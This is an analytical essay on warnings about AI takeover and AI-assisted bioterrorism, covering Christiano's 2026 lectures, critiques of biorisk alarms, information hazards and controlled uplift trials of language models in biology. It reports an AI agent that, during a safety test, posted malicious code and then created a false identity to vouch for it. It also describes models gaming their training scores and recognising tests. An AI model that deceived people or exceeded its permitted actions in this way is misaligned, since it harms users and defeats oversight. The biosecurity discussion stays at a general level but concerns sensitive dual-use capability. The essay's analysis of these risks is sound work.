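Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would kill the people alive today, including the listener and the listener's children. No one needs Parfit's argument about future generations to object to that, so their case depends much more on whether they are right about how likely it is.

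### How Christiano put it in November 2026

The most prominent recent example of speaking directly came from Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia).

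*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would consider even a bloodless one terrible, because humans would no longer govern themselves. If companies developed AI as fast as they could, he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip". He said the risk over the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His warning is therefore about loss of control, with extinction as one possible result, and it is more qualified than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He was blunter with his audience, telling them that the most likely cause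 of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

Much of Christiano's reasoning concerns how companies train AI. Training rewards a model for scoring well, not for doing what people want, and models are learning to game the scoring. When he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that such training could in theory lead AI agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they had done, and that recent incidents had shown this was more than a theory, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (凤凰网, 2026). In Toronto he described one of those incidents. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a public software site. When the software's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a false identity to vouch for the code.

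He also expects AI to speed up AI research so much that companies lose control of what they are building. Tests may not give enough warning because, as Amodei said, models can recognise them. Governments might also respond badly. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his suggestion that an AI system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, its makers or the state.

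The incident with the false identity is evidence that an AI agent will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but not that AI systems could overpower a government. For that, Christiano relies on a forecast of how capable they will soon become. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that other leading figures in the field had backed a similar warning from inside Anthropic.

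Some of the press was hostile. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, called the lecture a "bizarre appearance" and asked why someone with these beliefs would sit on OpenAI's board. People who talk about extinction evidently face suspicion about their motives too, as people who talk about misuse do. Coverage can also omit conditions that a speaker included. Wilkins wrote of a coin toss over "the next year or so", but Christiano had been talking about three years of development at full speed.

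### Is the risk "speculative"?

Critics often call extinction warnings speculative. People who give the warnings object that this confuses being unprecedented with being unlikely. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* gives the example of nuclear winter. There was no risk of one in 1900, because nobody knew how to build nuclear weapons, so the absence of nuclear winters up to that point was no guide to the danger in 1960. Similarly, humanity's long survival suggests that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours, but it is little help in judging a technology that didn't exist until recently.

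A very low estimate also needs support. On his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered a commenter who was all but certain that human-level AI would not arrive. Alexander replied that being wrong only one time in a million would mean making a million predictions about equally difficult questions and getting all but one right, and hardly anybody is that good at predicting technology.

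Critics can accept all of this and still ask where the higher numbers come from. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but nobody has comparable data for AI takeover. Hinton has put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20 percent but said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling 10 percent a reasonable figure to give governments and, on another occasion, putting the risk above 50 percent. Three of the five experts asked in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no. Without past cases to count, it is hard to show that any of these people are wrong.

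The critics are right that nobody can defend a precise figure, but that is no reason to treat the risk as zero. It does limit what a careful speaker can claim. One can say there is a serious chance of extinction despite a lot of uncertainty about how AI systems will behave, but the claim that everyone will die depends on a whole chain of predictions being correct.

The same standard applies to warnings about misuse. Their main claim is easier to test, but no small group has ever caused a pandemic that killed millions, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of that either.

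## The case that warnings of AI-assisted bioterrorism are overdrawn or harmful

Other critics object to the biological warning itself, regardless of any claim about extinction. Some think AI adds little to what an attacker could already do, or that people are warning about the wrong attacker. Others argue that discussing bioterrorism wastes money and gives terrorists ideas. Few critics hold all of these views, and the belief that AI adds little is hard to reconcile with the fear that warnings will inspire attacks.

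### How much AI adds

The sceptical argument about marginal risk comes mainly from Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed public research on whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack and whether biological design tools help people make something dangerous. For chatbots, they wanted to know how much a model helps someone who already has internet access. An early, alarming study could not show this because it gave chatbots to a few groups of students but had no comparison group with only the internet. Two later studies included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

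They did not rely only on those results, which came from small studies that could easily have missed a real effect. They described an attack as a chain of steps from harmful intention through laboratory work to release. Information helps mostly near the start, and they knew of no study that connected better information to success in the later steps. A model could therefore make planning much easier without making a successful attack much more likely.

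Their conclusion about current models is now out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that by April 2025 OpenAI, whose earlier test was part of their evidence, had judged that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. In July 2026, the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism reported that 15 of 27 tested models gave information about weapons of mass destruction beyond what was publicly available, according to a 2026 article by the national security analyst Peter Bergen for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

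Peppin and colleagues' method has held up better than their conclusion. The Tech Against Terrorism test, for example, also covers only information and doesn't show what anyone could do with it in a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues also warned that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility of AI increasing biological risk, and they expected to have to reassess each generation of models. Anyone who cites them in late 2026 as proof that AI adds nothing to the risk is ignoring that warning.

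Commercial interest may be a problem on this side too. Four of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which build language models. The paper recommends concentrating on models made for biology instead of on all general-purpose models, which would suit a company that sells general-purpose models. The other nine authors came from universities and a research institute, so the possible bias is a reason to check the argument but not to discard it.

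Even if a trial convincingly showed that a chatbot provides uplift, it wouldn't show that anybody is preparing an attack. Milton Leitenberg, a University of Maryland scholar who had studied biological weapons for four decades, distinguished vulnerability from threat. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg (2009) criticised a US official who proposed to illustrate the "current biological threat environment" by modelling an attack on a city. Such a model shows what would happen if somebody attacked, but not that anybody is preparing to. The evidence on intentions is still thin. A workshop report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research, CGSR (2026), describes specialists as having "a clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat".

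### Who the attacker is

Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a TIME article, that AI companies and their advisers concentrate too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave states and organised terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson works on biosecurity at a British think tank. They accept that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have fallen, and they are glad that AI companies pay attention to this.

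Hersman and Nelson also object to using pandemic viruses as a stand-in for every other weapon. Chemical weapons and explosives involve different technical steps, so a model that is safe in one area may not be safe in another, yet some companies publish test results only for pandemics. They worry that somebody who uses AI to explore a smaller attack today may be practicing for a biological one, and that a system built to detect only catastrophic threats would miss the signs. They recommend that companies and governments share what they know, because governments have classified intelligence about who wants such weapons and companies can see what their users are asking.

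Richard Moulange, a British biosecurity researcher, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that work on AI and biology had fixated on novices, when the real danger came from "mid-tier actors".

The complaint is partly unfair to the companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reproduces their written standards, and Anthropic's upper biological threshold gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the attackers it covers. But Anthropic has also said that, under a literal reading, many models would already count as giving such attackers significant help, so the written threshold is a poor guide to what worries the company. Some researchers chose the narrow focus knowingly. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* deals with lone attackers and very small groups, but calls this "just one narrow" pathway and says that misuse by states needs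 separate analysis.

An AI company has a decent reason to think first about individuals, because its safeguards are most likely to stop untrained people, who may have no other expert to ask. A state has its own biologists and laboratories and could use a model without filters, so a chatbot's refusal would not hinder it much. But the people the safeguards are most likely to stop need not be the people most likely to attack, and a government that copied the company's priorities could prepare for the wrong attack.

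Al Mauroni, a longtime analyst of weapons of mass destruction, goes much further in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He quotes Hersman and Nelson with interest but doubts nearly every attacker they mention. An angry loner with a high-school education would have to make the weapon correctly, deliver it unnoticed and keep the plan secret. Mauroni asks why such a person wouldn't simply buy a rifle. He thinks states with weapons programmes could manage with older agents, which might be harder to trace than an engineered one. He also challenges readers to name a terrorist group that wants to make biological weapons with AI.

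He grants that an unrestricted model could help with the middle stages of the work, but he thinks the first and last stages would remain big obstacles. His argument depends heavily on whether he is right about the practical skill those stages require.

The rifle argument is a good one for most violent people. As Bergen notes, the gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did. The argument is less reassuring about the rare person who wants to kill more people than any gunman could. Mauroni's doubts about states have also become harder to maintain since Anthropic disclosed its five cases in September. According to the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), one of them may have involved a state or military research group.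 This suggests that such groups find chatbots useful, though it doesn't prove that there is a weapons programme.

### The record of false alarms

Mauroni relies on Leitenberg's 2005 report for the US Army War College, in which Leitenberg accused officials and experts of having exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism for a decade. According to the summary in the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), he thought this had happened because people had begun to call any use of biological weapons "bioterrorism", even by governments. This made it easy to credit terrorists with abilities that only states had. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by citing evidence that a model helps trained virologists and then describing an attack by somebody who has never worked in a laboratory.

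Leitenberg also found that planners had chosen frightening assumptions. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, when the historical average was three. The exercise influenced Vice President Dick Cheney, whose office pushed the government to emphasise bioterrorism. Between the anthrax letters and 2009, the United States authorised $57 billion for biological defence. Leitenberg thought that a good part of the money for vaccines and drugs should have gone towards influenza, which killed about 36,000 Americans in an average year. Senator Bill Frist, who had co-written the legislation that began the spending, said in 2005 that a bioterrorist attack was inevitable within ten years, but no mass-casualty attack occurred in that time.

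Bergen gives the Iraq War as a worse example of what such fears can do. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration became preoccupied with terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq in the false belief that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might share them. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. Bergen nevertheless takes the warnings about AI more seriously, partly because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since industry leaders have interests of their own. His better reason is that the technical barriers that defeated earlier terrorists may now be falling.

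Past false alarms don't show that the current alarm is false, and Leitenberg never claimed that an attack was impossible. In a conclusion that Pearson quotes in a review, he called it "an event of extremely low probability" that might still kill many people. Some biological defence spending also helps against natural outbreaks. The past false alarms are a reason to examine the assumptions behind new warnings, and some recent warnings about AI rest on weak ones.

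At a White House briefing, Casagrande showed officials test tubes of ingredients that a chatbot had suggested. The ingredients were unassembled, and the demonstration did not test whether a novice could have done anything with them. Yet Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, took the demonstration to confirm that "anyone with an internet connection" could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction.

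In the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the headline of *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", 2026) advertises the 40,000 toxic molecules that an AI system generated in six hours. Those molecules were potential chemical weapons, not biological ones, and Bergen repeats the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's caution that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them or that they would work. The summary under the headline is more careful, and says that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

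### How a warning can help an attacker

An accurate warning can do harm too. The usual term for this problem, *information hazard*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Specific data, such as the design of a weapon, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, because a capable person may be able to work out the details.

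Attention hazards are less obvious, because they can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless options. If experts keep discussing how to defend against one kind of weapon, they show that person where to look. Bostrom gives the example of viral attacks, and adds that the better defenders are at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy.

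The best-known evidence that warnings can draw terrorists' attention to chemical and biological weapons comes from al-Qaeda. In 2001, Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal bought two computers in Kabul that, according to the seller, came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. They contained a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they could be made simply, with "easily available materials".

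René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna print the passage in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, and the same wording appears in a book by Bergen, as reproduced on the website 911plus. Leitenberg's quotation adds "[BW]", for biological weapons, after "them". Al-Zawahiri had written only "these weapons", and Bergen takes him to mean chemical weapons as well.

Al-Qaeda started its programme the next month, with a budget of a few thousand dollars. Leitenberg concluded that overheated American talk had "specifically provoked" the group's efforts, and that if terrorists ever succeeded with a biological weapon, much of the blame would belong to those who had raised the alarm. The message doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) describes al-Qaeda's programmes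 as the result of a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought that Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo had sparked the group's interest. American warnings may well have drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons in particular, but the group would probably have wanted weapons of mass destruction without them.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. He didn't explain how to make or spread it. If he did attract al-Qaeda's interest, then a warning can be an attention hazard even when it leaves out every technical detail.

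Sceptics cannot easily argue both that biological weapons are beyond terrorists and that warnings are dangerous because they tempt terrorists to try them. Al-Qaeda's work on anthrax was, in Leitenberg's words, "incompetent in the extreme", and the group never obtained a usable strain. If terrorists cannot make these weapons, a warning that tempts them to try wastes their time, and could even save lives by diverting them from bombs. The warning is dangerous only if the people it attracts could become capable of an attack. Those with most reason to worry about attention hazards are therefore people who believe that AI gives attackers substantial help, such as Amodei, who also gives some of the most prominent warnings. Sceptics can reply that terrorists' interest may last until technology makes an attack feasible, but they would then be conceding that it might become feasible.

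The hazard also depends on who the attacker is. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that a few sophisticated adversaries will probably discover an easy insight themselves, so publishing it helps them little, while many unsophisticated ones might never discover it. If Moulange is right that skilled people are the main danger, public warnings teach them less than Leitenberg feared. Warnings about lone novices are the most likely to give the people they describe a new idea.

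Warnings of extinction from loss of control carry little of this risk, because no listener could build a superintelligence alone. They might make governments or companies more eager to build one first, which is a kind of attention hazard, but these actors already know that the technology exists and have many other reasons to want it. An extinction warning that uses an engineered plague as its example, however, also carries the risk of a warning about biological attacks.

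The features that make the misuse warning persuasive also make it more hazardous. People can't test a claim unless it is fairly specific, or picture a scenario unless it is fairly detailed, but each added detail narrows an attacker's search. Bostrom also uses the term *evocation hazard* for the risk that a vivid description will stir up harmful states of mind that dry prose would not.

### What a public warning can leave out

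Withholding warnings can also do harm. The people who defend against biological attacks include doctors, DNA sellers and legislators, and most of them will not prepare for a threat they have never heard of. Lewis and colleagues argue that secrecy can do as much harm as openness. In one case they describe, researchers reported in 2013 what they believed was a new toxin that existing antidotes could not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. This also restricted who could work on an antidote. When other laboratories examined the organism that produced it, their results indicated that existing antidotes did work, so the secrecy may have prolonged a false alarm.

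Trying to suppress a subject can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. The head of MI5 has also talked about AI and bioterrorism in a public speech, so it is too late to keep the general idea quiet. One more general warning probably adds little to an attacker's knowledge, although Bostrom would object that repetition still makes an idea more prominent.

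Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. For a public warning, that usually means naming the kind of harm, the evidence for it and the remedy, while leaving out the method. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense roughly follows this approach in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). In the introduction, it says that AI is changing how people can create and detect biological threats, then calls for investment in disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments, model safeguards and synthesis screening. Legislators can act on this information, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing.

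Researchers who find a weakness in a safeguard need to reveal more, at least to somebody. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises them to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard. For example, somebody who finds a gap in DNA screening should not make something dangerous to prove it, which could be a crime even with good intentions. Another solution is to limit who sees the details. Kiowa County Press' *AI making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* reports that CivAI, an organisation that demonstrates the dangers of AI, has shown a journalist how a current model might help with a biological threat but keeps the demonstration from the public so that it doesn't inspire anyone. Casagrande likewise gave his briefing to officials in private, though he and others have since described it publicly.

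Leitenberg had to make this choice himself in his 2009 review, where he criticised US government scientists for publishing a paper that he thought revealed too much about producing a weapon. He withheld the reference to the paper and said so in the footnote.

Press coverage in 2026 mostly left out methods but varied in how much else it revealed. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) conveys the danger with one general point, that information used to make a vaccine can also help somebody make a weapon. The New York Times went further in April, when it examined chats about biological weapons that scientists had shared. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that the newspaper withheld material an expert considered too dangerous but described the general idea behind several possible attacks. In Bostrom's terms, it avoided the worst data hazards but may still have created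 an attention hazard.

Jetelina's article is fairly specific about Anthropic's five cases, giving the type of organism or toxin and what the user was trying to achieve. But it also says that Anthropic banned the accounts, and that faster access to knowledge doesn't remove the need for laboratory work. That last point matters because al-Zawahiri remembered from the American warnings that the weapons were easy to make. Hiebert called the ingredients in Casagrande's test tubes "easily available", and the same words appear in al-Zawahiri's message. A speaker who believes that an attack would still be difficult for most people should say so, even if it makes the warning less dramatic.

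## Do language models help people do dangerous biology? The controlled trials

Experiments can partly show how hard an attack would still be for somebody with a chatbot. A May 2026 literature review found eleven trials that compared people who had a language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, with people who did not. Models clearly help novices with written biology problems, but they seem to help much less, and may not help at all, when novices have to do the work by hand. For trained biologists, there is some evidence about planning but none from a laboratory.

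### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial has the same design as a drug trial. Researchers recruit volunteers, give one group a language model and the internet and the other group only the internet, and set everyone the same task. If the AI group does better by more than chance would explain, the model probably helped.

Researchers have to assign volunteers to groups at random, because if volunteers chose their own group, the most confident might all choose the AI, and nobody could tell afterwards whether their success was due to the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory so far, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) An independent statistician assigned the groups using a program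 that drew on random numbers from a US government agency.

The internet-only group matters just as much, because people learned biology from textbooks and videos long before chatbots existed. Without such a group, a trial shows only that people with a chatbot can find things out, which was the flaw in the early student study that Peppin and colleagues criticised. Active Site let its internet group use search engines, online textbooks and videos but blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries above search results. Four of the group's 76 members later reported occasionally using AI for study anyway, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

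The task is a harmless substitute for dangerous work and requires similar skills. Statistical methods can't settle how well results on it would carry over to the dangerous work, so that remains a matter of judgement.

Researchers also need to choose the main outcome in advance. A trial with five tasks and several ways of scoring each allows dozens of comparisons, and someone who looked at the data first could usually find one that favoured the AI and one that didn't. Active Site publicly registered its main outcome before the volunteers started work. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples, so the staff who assessed them didn't know whose they were. The researchers lowered one threshold for success after the trial because the materials they had supplied made the original too hard to reach, but they made the change before they knew which group anyone was in.

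### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site's 153 volunteers had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they weren't typical members of the public. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve, but the volunteers had to find the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need.

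They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three resemble the core steps in making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and Active Site had registered completion of all three as its main outcome. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone, including the internet group, had four hours of training in using a language model.

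Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Some summaries of the trial wrongly report that nobody finished.

The P-value for this comparison was 0.759, which means that if the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped people finish, but nine finishers are far too few to show that AI doesn't help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models having cut people's chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by about two and a half.

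Active Site had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed, but far fewer did. The experts and superforecasters it surveyed also overestimated how many would succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

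The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated a 1.42-fold improvement with AI on a "typical" task of this kind (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome, but it is still the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the lab. It suggests that the models probably helped somewhat, and probably by less than threefold.

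Other results point the same way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and significant. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the internet group completed the step. So the models seem to have helped people start and get further, but too few in either group reached the end for a difference to show there.

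Amodei said that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Active Site tested models from the same months, and its results for novices doing physical work are compatible with a doubling but probably not with a tripling. Amodei may have had other kinds of task in mind, since much of Anthropic's testing concerns written plans.

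A sceptic can point out that even under the most favourable estimate for the core sequence, roughly 85 percent of novices with AI would have failed, despite being given a laboratory, materials and funding. The trial also simplified some of the work and never required anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. Someone more worried can answer that nine of the 153 near-beginners did succeed within two months, five of them without AI, and that a low success rate still matters if many people try. Both readings are fair. They differ over how many people would try, which no trial can measure.

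The May review found only one other controlled laboratory trial with novices, and it was much smaller. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) had ten people try to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, some of them with a language model. The group with the model did a little better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been luck. Wrong answers from the model delayed some participants. The pilot is consistent with Active Site's result, but it was too small to show much either way on its own.

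### Novices at a computer

The results look very different when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm.) Some were multiple-choice questions about virology or laboratory methods, and others were long programming projects that people could spend up to 13 hours on.

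Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had already taken four of the tests without AI, and the assisted novices beat them on three.

The exact multiple isn't very informative. Zhang and colleagues describe a gain of about fourfold as the most extreme result on any single test, so most of the tests must have shown smaller gains than the headline figure suggests. The questions were also very hard, and when the internet group gets few answers right, a modest number of extra correct answers produces a large ratio.

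The design was also looser than Active Site's. Ten participants without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice questions, and the researchers alternated them between AI and no AI from one task to the next instead of assigning them at random. Using the same people in both conditions cancels out differences in ability, but the sample is still only ten people, even though they gave hundreds of answers. The other 47 participants, who did the programming projects, had scientific training and could code. The researchers assigned them at random. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

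The comparison with experts also favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time. The experts would presumably have done better with more time.

A gain this large is unlikely to come entirely from such flaws. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which may be more revealing. Participants ignored good answers or asked for them badly, and the researchers conclude that they weren't getting the best available help from the models. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite safeguards, though these were mid-2025 models and developers have since added protections.

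### Why the two results differ

The choice of models can't explain the gap, because participants in both trials could use many of the same ones: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The gap must come from differences in the tasks, the participants or how the researchers scored them.

At a computer, the answer is the end of the task. If a model produces the right answer and the novice copies it, the novice scores as well as the model. In a laboratory, the right answer is where the work begins. Somebody has to carry it out with clean technique over several days and notice when something is going wrong. Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and they suggest that watching a demonstration conveys such skills better than reading text. (Much of this is tacit knowledge, though more novices than expected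 learned to grow cells without a teacher.)

The internet was also a stronger baseline in the laboratory. More than half of Active Site's internet group grew cells, so no model could have doubled the success rate on that task. A difficult multiple-choice question leaves far more room for improvement, because the answer may not be on any page that a novice could find and understand.

The models also often recommended the wrong sequences or materials in the DNA task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. An experienced biologist might have caught the errors, but a novice has little to check them against. A mistake in a laboratory project can waste a week or ruin everything that depends on that step, whereas a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test affects only one question.

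Between the second and eighth weeks of Active Site's trial, volunteers with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used the models most didn't do better at growing cells than those who used them least. Four in ten of the volunteers with AI never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined one and advised on what had gone wrong. Better training in how to use the models might therefore have produced a larger effect, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

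Part of the gap comes from scoring. Active Site's main outcome required success in all three core tasks. The step-by-step analysis, which gave credit for partial progress, looks more like the computer result, with the AI group ahead at almost every step. The stricter outcome is more relevant to the danger, though, because an attacker who makes only partial progress hasn't succeeded. The computer trials measure a real, large effect on one of the things an attack requires, but the danger also depends on the others, so "four times" isn't a measure of how much the danger increases.

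### Trained biologists

People who already know biology may get more out of a model than novices do, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

Peppin and colleagues based their sceptical conclusion on the two earliest controlled studies, both from 2024. RAND had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan a biological attack on paper. One of the two models it tested slightly lowered the planners' scores and the other slightly raised them, but neither effect was significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused many of their questions. OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4, which refused fewer questions, with 50 people who had doctorate-level training and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students' answers by 0.25, but neither gain was significant.

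Those models are obsolete. The studies matter now mainly because they were early to suggest that refusals can hide a model's abilities and that models might help experts more than novices.

More recent evidence comes mostly from Anthropic. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the new model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked 18 places where a mistake would make the entire procedure fail. Anthropic used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. It also had the model write protocols alone, with access to software tools.

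| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group, averaging 0.64 of the total marks against 0.37, according to the May 2026 review. But nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one had two critical failures, either of which would have ruined the work. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. It also stressed that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

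These groups are small, with only six people in the internet-only group of the 2026 trial. Biologists who used Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who used the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four, or perhaps by chance. The May review puts the uplift from Opus 4.5 in the 2025 trial at 1.97-fold, while marks of 0.64 with the stronger Opus 4.6 and 0.37 without it amount to only 1.7-fold. This difference does not show that uplift is shrinking, because with six people in one comparison group and eleven in the other, the ratio can move that far when a couple of participants do poorly.

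Mythos Preview alone did about as well as biologists working with it (last row of the table), which may matter more than the uplift. Similarly, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study often matched or beat the novices who used them. The human is becoming less important to the result on written tasks, so it is becoming more useful to ask whether anybody could carry out a plan than how much a model helps somebody write one.

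Anthropic also had ten biologists use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. Specialists in virology or biological defence did a similar exercise and produced plans they considered largely feasible. But Anthropic notes that such specialists can produce credible plans without the model, and there was no comparison group of specialists working without it, so this isn't evidence of uplift. The specialists' median rating of the model's help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, which would have meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's.

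Later exercises point to the same weakness. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while those who didn't know how carried them forward. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. In Esvelt (2025), graduate-trained biologists tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar kind of organism. Those with a model did slightly worse than those without, partly because it misled them with invented facts.

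All of this evidence is about plans. The May 2026 review found no trial in which trained biologists worked in a laboratory with and without AI, which is the largest gap in the literature. If Moulange is right that the danger lies with "mid-tier actors", the best laboratory evidence is about novices rather than the people who pose the danger. A finding that novices struggle to turn advice into results doesn't show that a competent microbiologist would struggle too.

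### What the developers' ratings mean

Developers have to choose a model's protections before such trials exist. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new types of weapon.

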